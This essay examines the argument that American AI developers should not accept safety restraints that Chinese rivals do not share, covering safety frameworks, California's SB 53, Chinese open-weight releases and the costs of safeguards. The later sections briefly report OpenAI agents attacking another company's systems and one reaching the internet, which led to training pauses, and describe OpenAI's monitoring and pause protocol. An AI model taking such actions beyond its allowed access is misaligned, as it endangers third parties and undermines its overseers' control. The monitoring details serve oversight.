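# The China competition argument against unilateral restraint by American AI developers

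## Safety frameworks and the Chinese developers who changed the debate

In American debates over artificial intelligence (AI), supporters of the China competition argument hold that safety commitments binding only American companies will slow those companies down and let Chinese companies not bound by them take the lead. Officials, investors and some AI companies have raised the argument against state laws and proposals to slow development. They oppose unilateral restraint, meaning a slowdown or extra safeguards without any assurance that rivals will do the same.

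The argument concerns the few companies, called frontier developers, that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2023 the American ones began to publish promises about what they would do if a model became dangerous. In January 2025 Chinese developers began to release models close enough to the American ones that a delay of a few months seemed to put the American lead at risk.

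### From test to release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections Anthropic would need to have in place for each. A capability threshold is the level at which stronger protections become due. The protections (testing, misuse filters, monitoring, security) are called safeguards.

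When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, one threshold in its policy was whether a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had the model with its refusals removed. According to the model's safety report, the plans written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group's. A better plan is still a long way from a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. But it could no longer rule this out, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

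Some of those safeguards were meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller models that read prompts and answers in real time and block those related to weapons. Others were meant to prevent theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic therefore limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, copying it at that speed would give security staff time to notice. The company released the model with these measures in place.

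If the protections had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back. GovAI notes that the original version went further, committing Anthropic to pause development as well as deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Pausing development has different downsides from delaying deployment.

A release delay postpones the public release of a finished model, while a development delay postpones the next model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and spends until March testing it and adding filters. If its researchers use the model internally during that time and its chips have already moved on to the next training run, the successor arrives on schedule. The company loses two months of sales and user feedback. If it instead postpones the next training run until it has better protections, later models are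 delayed by two months too. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of delay because they mostly compare publicly available models. By that measure, a release delay shrinks a company's lead even when its internal progress hasn't slowed.

A developer needs a large amount of compute, meaning chips and the processing they perform, for months to train a model, and then a continuous supply to run the model for customers. Safety tests and monitoring use the same supply, so if a company is short of chips, a safeguard meant only to delay a release may also slow the next model.

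### What is voluntary and what SB 53 requires

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the coding startup Magic. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, made the Seoul promise, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three among those that had not yet published.

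The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced the original pledge to pause with one that depends partly on where Anthropic's rivals stand.

California turned part of this practice into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must:

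- publish a framework and comply with it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- refrain from punishing employees who raise the alarm about catastrophic risks.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but each company decides what its framework says. The act sets no capability threshold, prescribes no particular filter and gives no official the power to stop a release. A company can loosen its rules if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This matters for the China competition argument because SB 53 itself requires companies to complete paperwork and follow their published frameworks. Any longer delay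 comes from a company's own commitments.

### The Chinese developers and their open weights

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and also backs Moonshot. Zhipu, a Beijing company that came out of Tsinghua University and now trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM series. MiniMax is a Shanghai startup. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, describes a lead that kept changing hands during 2026, with DeepSeek's V4 in April, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Meituan, a food delivery platform, also released a large model, which it said it had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

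Almost all of these Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access by subscription or by the token (a fragment of a word). Gordon reports that Chinese companies release weights to gain market share, and are willing to give up profit to make their models a de facto standard. They are also short of computing power, and releasing the weights lets other firms run the models on their own chips. A cloud company in the United States can host a Chinese model and pay only for hardware and electricity. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin adds that open release enlists developers around the world to test and improve the models. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that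 China should encourage open source. Alibaba, however, has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

The strategy has won users. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many providers, all came from Chinese companies, according to Gordon. That ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. American companies have also built products on Chinese weights. Cursor, a widely used American coding tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on a Kimi model.

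Open release also weakens safeguards. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the think tank's interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that users who have a model's weights can remove its built-in protections relatively easily. A developer can filter, monitor or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

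### January 2025: DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported results on a par with o1, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a license that allowed commercial use. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

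The most widely repeated figure was about $5.6 million, which many people took for the cost of creating R1. It came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the earlier model from which the company built R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In the report, the company said that the total covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded the price of buying the chips. In September 2025 the company put the additional chip time for R1 itself at $294,000. The training was cheap, but the popular comparison set the cost of one training run against the entire budgets of American companies.

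On January 27, a week after the release, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value, close to $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese startup could match OpenAI with so little compute, American companies might not need all the chips they had ordered. R1 was awkward for Washington too, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with those limits. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models to acquire some of their abilities. The Navy and several states told staff not to use DeepSeek's products.

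### July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a day before the Shanghai conference opened, and posted the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and was the largest open-weight model to that date. It is far too big for a home computer, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips.

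This time the surprise was quality. Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it beat the other models tested. Some press reports described K3 more favorably than Moonshot did. Gordon wrote that by the company's account K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but the post uses those words only about one test, on rewriting low-level code for chips. K3 did rank first for front-end coding on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months.

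Analysts disagreed about how far Kimi K3 trailed American models. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at "a matter of weeks". McGuire thought six months more likely for hacking abilities, based on a joint British and American government test of K3.

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3. Bank of America analysts called this the highest price yet for a Chinese model, according to O'Brien (2026) in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*. Fable 5 cost $50, a little over three times as much, whereas o1 had cost 27 times as much as R1.

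The market reaction was milder than in 2025 and harder to interpret, because a sell-off in chip stocks had already begun. On July 17 the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7% despite reporting a large rise in profit, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. Zhipu, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell almost 30% in Hong Kong, which is hard to explain simply as China gaining at America's expense.

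Washington went further than it had over R1. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He also said, in remarks Chiacu reported for Reuters, that the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department register that restricts American exports to listed firms, were both options. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Chinese firms' access to American chips. China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation charge and argued, in a statement that Georgetown University's CSET translated, that the practice is common in both countries.

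The administration defended open weights in general and aimed its threats at Chinese companies. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that distinction could become the basis for acting against those companies without broadly limiting the open models that businesses and researchers increasingly rely on. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. An order followed in late July that barred DeepSeek's products from federal agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security made it public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

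Others in the United States pointed to domestic problems. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, responded to K3 with "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026). Within a day of the launch, Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) had collected reactions from the investor Vinod Khosla, who blamed immigration policy, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked what a trillion dollars of American spending had bought. Moonshot's announcement contained no evidence that could show which of the three men was right.

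## What the argument claims and who makes it

Sacks blamed regulation for Kimi K3 in a single line, without explaining how regulation would lose the race. Supporters of the China competition argument seldom explain this, and critics often answer its crudest form. A careful supporter would have to defend five premises:

1. Safeguards cost American developers time.
2. The American lead is small enough for that time to matter.
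3. Losing the lead would do serious harm.
4. Chinese developers will not restrain themselves.
5. Speed protects the lead better than any other available measure.

Supporters conclude that American developers should not take on safety commitments that their Chinese rivals do not share.

If safeguards caused no delay, American developers could adopt them and keep their lead. With a lead of several years, they could spend a few months on testing and still be ahead. If a Chinese lead did no serious harm, staying ahead would matter mainly to shareholders. And if Chinese developers slowed down too, the gap would stay roughly the same.

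The premise about speed is harder to assess because it depends on a comparison. The United States can also protect a lead through other measures, such as export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad) and better security for model weights. If those measures delay China by more than safeguards delay American developers, the United States could adopt the safeguards and keep its lead. Supporters can answer that the country should have both the controls and the speed. That answer assumes the extra time is worth more than the safeguards, but most supporters never compare the two.

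Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the argument. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), he ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hegseth was talking about military uses of AI, where an opponent may strike first, and his reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to a company deciding when to release a chatbot.

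### Three versions of the conclusion

People who accept the premises draw different conclusions. Some oppose all safeguards that bind only Americans (the no-safeguards version). Others accept testing, audits and disclosure but oppose a halt in development that China does not join (the no-pause version). A third group would accept a slowdown that lasts no longer than the American lead (the lead-limit version). The no-safeguards version is the hardest to defend, because its supporters have to show that even a delay of a few weeks is too dangerous.

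In 2025 most politicians who invoked China were arguing against regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The next month OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the head of a technology trade group called "important in the race against China", but the ban never became law.

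These statements come close to the no-safeguards version of the argument. But Vance objected to "excessive" rules and Cruz to European ones, and neither was discussing the tests and filters that companies adopt voluntarily.

President Trump went further in September 2026. Two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*). Yet in the same post he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially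 bad" things, taking credit for restraining an American developer while rejecting new rules (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the clearest statement of the no-pause version on September 15, when he said, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," because "we will lose our edge to China". In the same remarks, he called for independent auditors and transparency (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had sounded closer to the no-safeguards version when he warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

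Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is hard to square with his warning about China, because Chinese developers would gain as much from a voluntary delay as from an equally long one imposed by Congress. His position makes more sense as a view about who should decide whether to slow down than as a view about competition with China.

In May 2025, Vance made the case against pausing alone. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China.

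Amodei, who was asking for a slowdown, used a version of the argument to limit how long it could last. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), his position is that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A seven-month lead would permit up to seven months of extra caution. Applying this limit requires knowing how large the lead is, and a developer that used all of it would have no margin for error.

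Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mostly about the harm of losing to China. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). But he did not want to free AI companies from accountability, and told them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, September 22, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The threat of liability gives companies a reason to test their models, so his position leaves room for some safeguards.

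Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, questioned the motives of OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 14 he told them not to seek regulatory protection in the name of slowing down, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026). That charge is separate from the China argument, because rules that shield large companies from smaller competitors would be objectionable even if China had no AI industry.

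Politicians in both parties believe that falling behind China would be harmful. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". But none of these politicians estimate how much delay safeguards would cause.

### What a month's delay does to the lead

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how a delay affects the lead:

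new lead = G − d(1 − f)

G is the lead and d is the length of an American delay, both in months. f is the share of that delay that the Chinese rival inherits because it copies American models. A rival that builds everything independently inherits none of the delay (f = 0) and catches up by the full d months. A rival that can only copy (f = 1) must wait for the American model, so a one-month delay to the original also delays the copy by a month.

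Suppose the lead is seven months and the delay is one month.

| f | Lead after a one-month delay | Delay that would use up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 7 months | none |

Setting the new lead to zero gives d = G/(1 − f), which produces the right-hand column. Amodei's limit matches the row where f is 0. If Chinese developers depend on American models for half their progress, American developers could slow down for twice as long as that limit before losing the lead.

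The same formula applies when a company speeds up. A company that skips a month of testing gains a full month on an independent rival, about two weeks on a rival that inherits half of any change in American speed, and nothing on a rival that only copies. So copying, which officials usually cite as a reason for urgency, also reduces what American developers can gain by hurrying.

Analysts disagree about the real values of all three quantities, and the result depends heavily on G. If the lead over an independent rival were only one month, a one-month delay would erase it.

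The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **Repeated delays.** One month on each of three successive models would cut a seven-month lead to four months if f is 0.
- **The kind of delay.** The formula does not distinguish a release delay from a development delay.
- **China's own speed.** Chinese developers may run short of chips or adopt safeguards of their own, and f may change as they improve.
- **The benefits of safeguards.** A serious accident could cost a company more time than the testing that would have prevented it.
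- **The value of a month.** The formula treats every month of lead as equally useful, whatever the models can do.

### Critics of the race

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes the no-safeguards version of the argument. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed always helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risk. He accepts national security as the goal and tests three assumptions: that speed produces a durable lead, that regulation seriously slows developers down, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

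On durability, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Regulation is an unlikely explanation, because no American law at the time could make a developer hold back a finished model. The trend could mean that speed does not produce a lasting lead, as Abiri concludes, or that American developers have no time to spare, as supporters of the competition argument say. Abiri's conclusion follows only if Chinese developers would have caught up at any American speed, which means a high f in the formula. A shrinking gap alone doesn't establish that.

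His evidence that regulation does little to slow innovation is weaker. Much of it concerns environmental law, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. But foreign carmakers must also meet American emission standards to sell cars in the United States, so the standards don't give them an advantage there, whereas the China argument is about commitments that bind only one side.

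Abiri's strongest point is that deregulation may weaken security. He considers three time horizons, which he takes from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he expects models without safeguards to help with cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, he fears that they will help small groups design and spread biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories could once make. In the long term, countries racing each other may deploy systems that nobody can control. If both governments drop their safeguards to get ahead, both face more of these dangers and neither gains an advantage.

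A supporter could reply that American filters achieve little if people can download a comparable Chinese model a few months later. This is a serious objection to Abiri's point about misuse, but a much weaker one to concern about the long-term danger, since an American system that escaped control would be dangerous whatever Chinese companies had released.

Arbel and Tokson, who are also law professors, reject the race metaphor. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compared the contest with China to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts landed on the moon. Competition in AI has no such end, and in their view one country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation.

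They also argue that a fast leader speeds up its competitors. OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, but its release showed competitors that reasoning models worked at scale, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Rivals can learn this way without copying any outputs, so the formula's f should cover more than distillation.

Racing may also create the conflict it is meant to prevent. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country reads the other's defensive steps as threats and responds in kind. If one side seemed close to a decisive weapon, the other might strike first. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes a similar point about Taiwan, citing a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were nearing human-level AI.

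Chinese commentators distrust American motives, much as some American officials expect no restraint from China. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

### Advantage without a finish line

Supporters' case doesn't depend on the AI race having a finish line, because military and economic advantages can build up for as long as a lead lasts. If American models can find a certain kind of software flaw seven months before Chinese models can, the United States can use those months to repair its own systems and look for openings in China's. If the next generation of models brings another seven-month head start, the advantage continues. On this view, the lack of a finish line is a reason to keep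 the lead indefinitely.

The economic version of the argument concerns whose models customers adopt. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" and describes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone else, or publishing the open-weight model that everyone builds on. By his account, China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and Beijing gains leverage over developing countries that adopt Chinese models.

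The two routes conflict. Bessent told Congress on September 15 that Chinese firms distill American closed models and that the United States needs more open-source AI, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. American open models might win users abroad, but Chinese developers could also download them, which would make the capability gap harder to maintain.

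Arbel and Tokson concede part of the case for a lasting lead. They say an American lead is "worth having" and acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. They also take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves, so that a small head start grows quickly. They doubt such a lead would last, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the limits. That question is unsettled, and if they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

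Amodei describes two ways Chinese AI projects could cause harm. They might run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control and then assumes that it would obey Beijing. But Amodei presents these as alternatives, so I don't think the contradiction is as deep as Bauschard suggests.

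Bauschard's other question, what the lead is in, is harder to answer. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or drones. Building drones takes more than a better model; it also takes minerals, components, engineers and a supply chain. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that what counts is how widely a country uses AI, and that China may be years ahead. China employs roughly 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States, and installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined.

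Klaassen and McDonald add that people will not adopt AI they distrust, and that safeguards therefore speed up adoption. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But the survey doesn't show that safeguards produce trust, and they themselves attribute much of the difference to decades in which technology visibly improved Chinese lives.

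The examples of lasting leads are a further problem for supporters. Arbel and Tokson attribute the leads in stealth and lithography to factories, huge investments and practical know-how that rivals can't easily copy. They expect a durable lead in AI to come from similar sources, such as chip design, data centers and power generation. Supporters can fairly reply that sales of new models help pay for the data centers, but testing a model for another month does not delay construction of a chip factory or power plant.

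## How much time safeguards have cost American developers

Companies rarely reveal when they would have released a model without testing it for dangerous abilities, so outsiders have trouble observing the delay that supporters of the China competition argument fear. Outsiders can look at estimates of what safety work costs and at announced delays. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the middle of 2026, companies announced only a few short delays. Longer ones followed, two of them after accidents at OpenAI.

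### The price of the tests

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander estimated the direct cost of the main duties in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Those duties are mostly tests of whether a model could help someone hack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, already run such tests on public models. Alexander guessed that their annual budgets were $5 million and $15 million, then raised the total to $25 million because AI companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.03% to 0.1% to that cost.

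He started with 0.1%, but people at AI companies told him that most of the cost came from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, so he settled on 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules he expected safety advocates to ask for next, which would require outside audits and technology that lets governments track where chips are.

Alexander assumed that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If safety work adds 2% to the cost of a training run and the budget stays fixed, the run has to shrink by a factor of 1.02:

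10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

The largest American model would then have 9.8 times the compute of the largest Chinese one instead of ten times. Alexander did not convert this loss into time, but he equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the loss can be estimated in months. The conversion below assumes that every doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead.

| Added cost per training run | Compute advantage left | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
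|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Alexander granted that his estimate might be too low by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules together could change the outcome of a close race. But he argued that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage than any safety rule under discussion.

His inputs are rough, but a bigger problem is that he estimated the cost of laws rather than of companies' own safeguards. A company that holds a model back for a month under its own framework loses far more than it spends on the tests. His 1% figure includes some delay, but that part is a guess by people he asked.

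### Coordination friction

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argued that the 1–2% figure holds only if a company can keep safety work strictly separate from everything else. In practice the two get mixed up. A researcher who needs a safety review before starting an experiment may wait two days for an answer that takes the reviewer an hour, and only the hour appears in the budget. Krishnan called this "coordination friction" and argued that it slows the whole organization.

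Krishnan's example was Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but in his view the department slows the business by much more than that. He conceded that it presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth the drag, since Facebook keeps it. The example shows how a budget share could understate the drag, but Krishnan gave no measurement of it.

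He also suspected that talented young researchers would avoid companies with heavy compliance. A reader with many friends in the field replied that strong researchers generally want to build AI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. Dario Amodei similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if safety commitments help a company hire, they make up for some of the time lost to friction.

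Krishnan thinks the size of the friction matters most if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves and the race is close, because then each month of delay matters. He suggests a six-month delay might be fine if AI systems improve themselves but the United States has a durable compute advantage. He gives little weight to self-improvement without human involvement, and he judged that most of the rules proposed at the time were not yet seriously holding companies back. He also regards much safety work as ordinary engineering, such as getting a model to do what users ask. Developers would do that work anyway, so it shouldn't count as a cost of safeguards.

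After its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, put the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, well above Alexander's range.

That figure applies only to the monitored work, and OpenAI did not say what share of its compute that work used. If the share was a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the company's total compute use, and if it was half, 10%.

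The system also takes up people's time. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Each false alarm can interrupt an experiment, which is the kind of burden Krishnan had in mind.

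The extra compute that safeguards require can fall. In early 2025, Anthropic published its first research on classifiers that block weapons-related answers. Those classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model. About a year later, the company reported a version that added roughly 1%.

### Delays on the record

The table lists the best-documented cases. Government decisions are in the last two rows.

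| Model | Delay or restriction | Stated reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), 2022–23 | About seven months from end of training to release | Safety and alignment work | OpenAI, before it had a framework |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | None announced | Possible help with biological weapons | Anthropic, under its framework |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models), July–August 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests before an irreversible release | OpenAI |
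| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), from April 2026 | Access for selected organizations only | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic, beyond what its framework required |
| OpenAI's newest models, July–August 2026 | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold until August 28 | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), August–September 2026 | Release about four weeks after OpenAI announced a slowdown; strongest hacking abilities restricted | Critical level of hacking ability | OpenAI, under its framework |
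| OpenAI's most capable models, September–October 2026 | Training pause of about four weeks | An agent had reached the internet | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Time to improve safeguards and security | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 12–July 1, 2026 | Withdrawn for 19 days | Export controls | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), 2026 | Limited first release | Government request | OpenAI, at the government's request |

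GPT-4 has the longest gap, but it is weak evidence of how much safety frameworks delay releases, because OpenAI did not publish one until December 2023. The company said it spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. It would have needed some of that work anyway to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The model was also in use for part of the gap, since Microsoft had been running a version of it in Bing for five weeks when OpenAI announced it.

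In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, where they had once had months. Some testers of o3, the successor to o1, had less than a week. According to one person who had tested GPT-4, testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. If they were right, competition was already weakening safeguards while politicians were warning that safeguards would make the United States lose the AI race.

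The delays to gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight models in years, show that safety may not be the only reason a release is delayed. In June 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release because of an unexpected research result. On July 11, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Moonshot released an earlier Kimi model, K2, the same day. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own models, but there is no public evidence that it acted on that reason. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5.

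Anthropic had its protections for Opus 4 ready at launch and announced no delay. In April 2026, it restricted Mythos Preview more than its framework required. It gave access only to selected companies and organizations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic gave up sales, but its own staff could still use the model.

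### Astra and the accidents at OpenAI

The clearest case of a framework slowing a developer came on August 7, 2026. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the company's framework, a model reaches that threshold if it can do either of two things without a person guiding each step:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, whatever the severity of the flaw;
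- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

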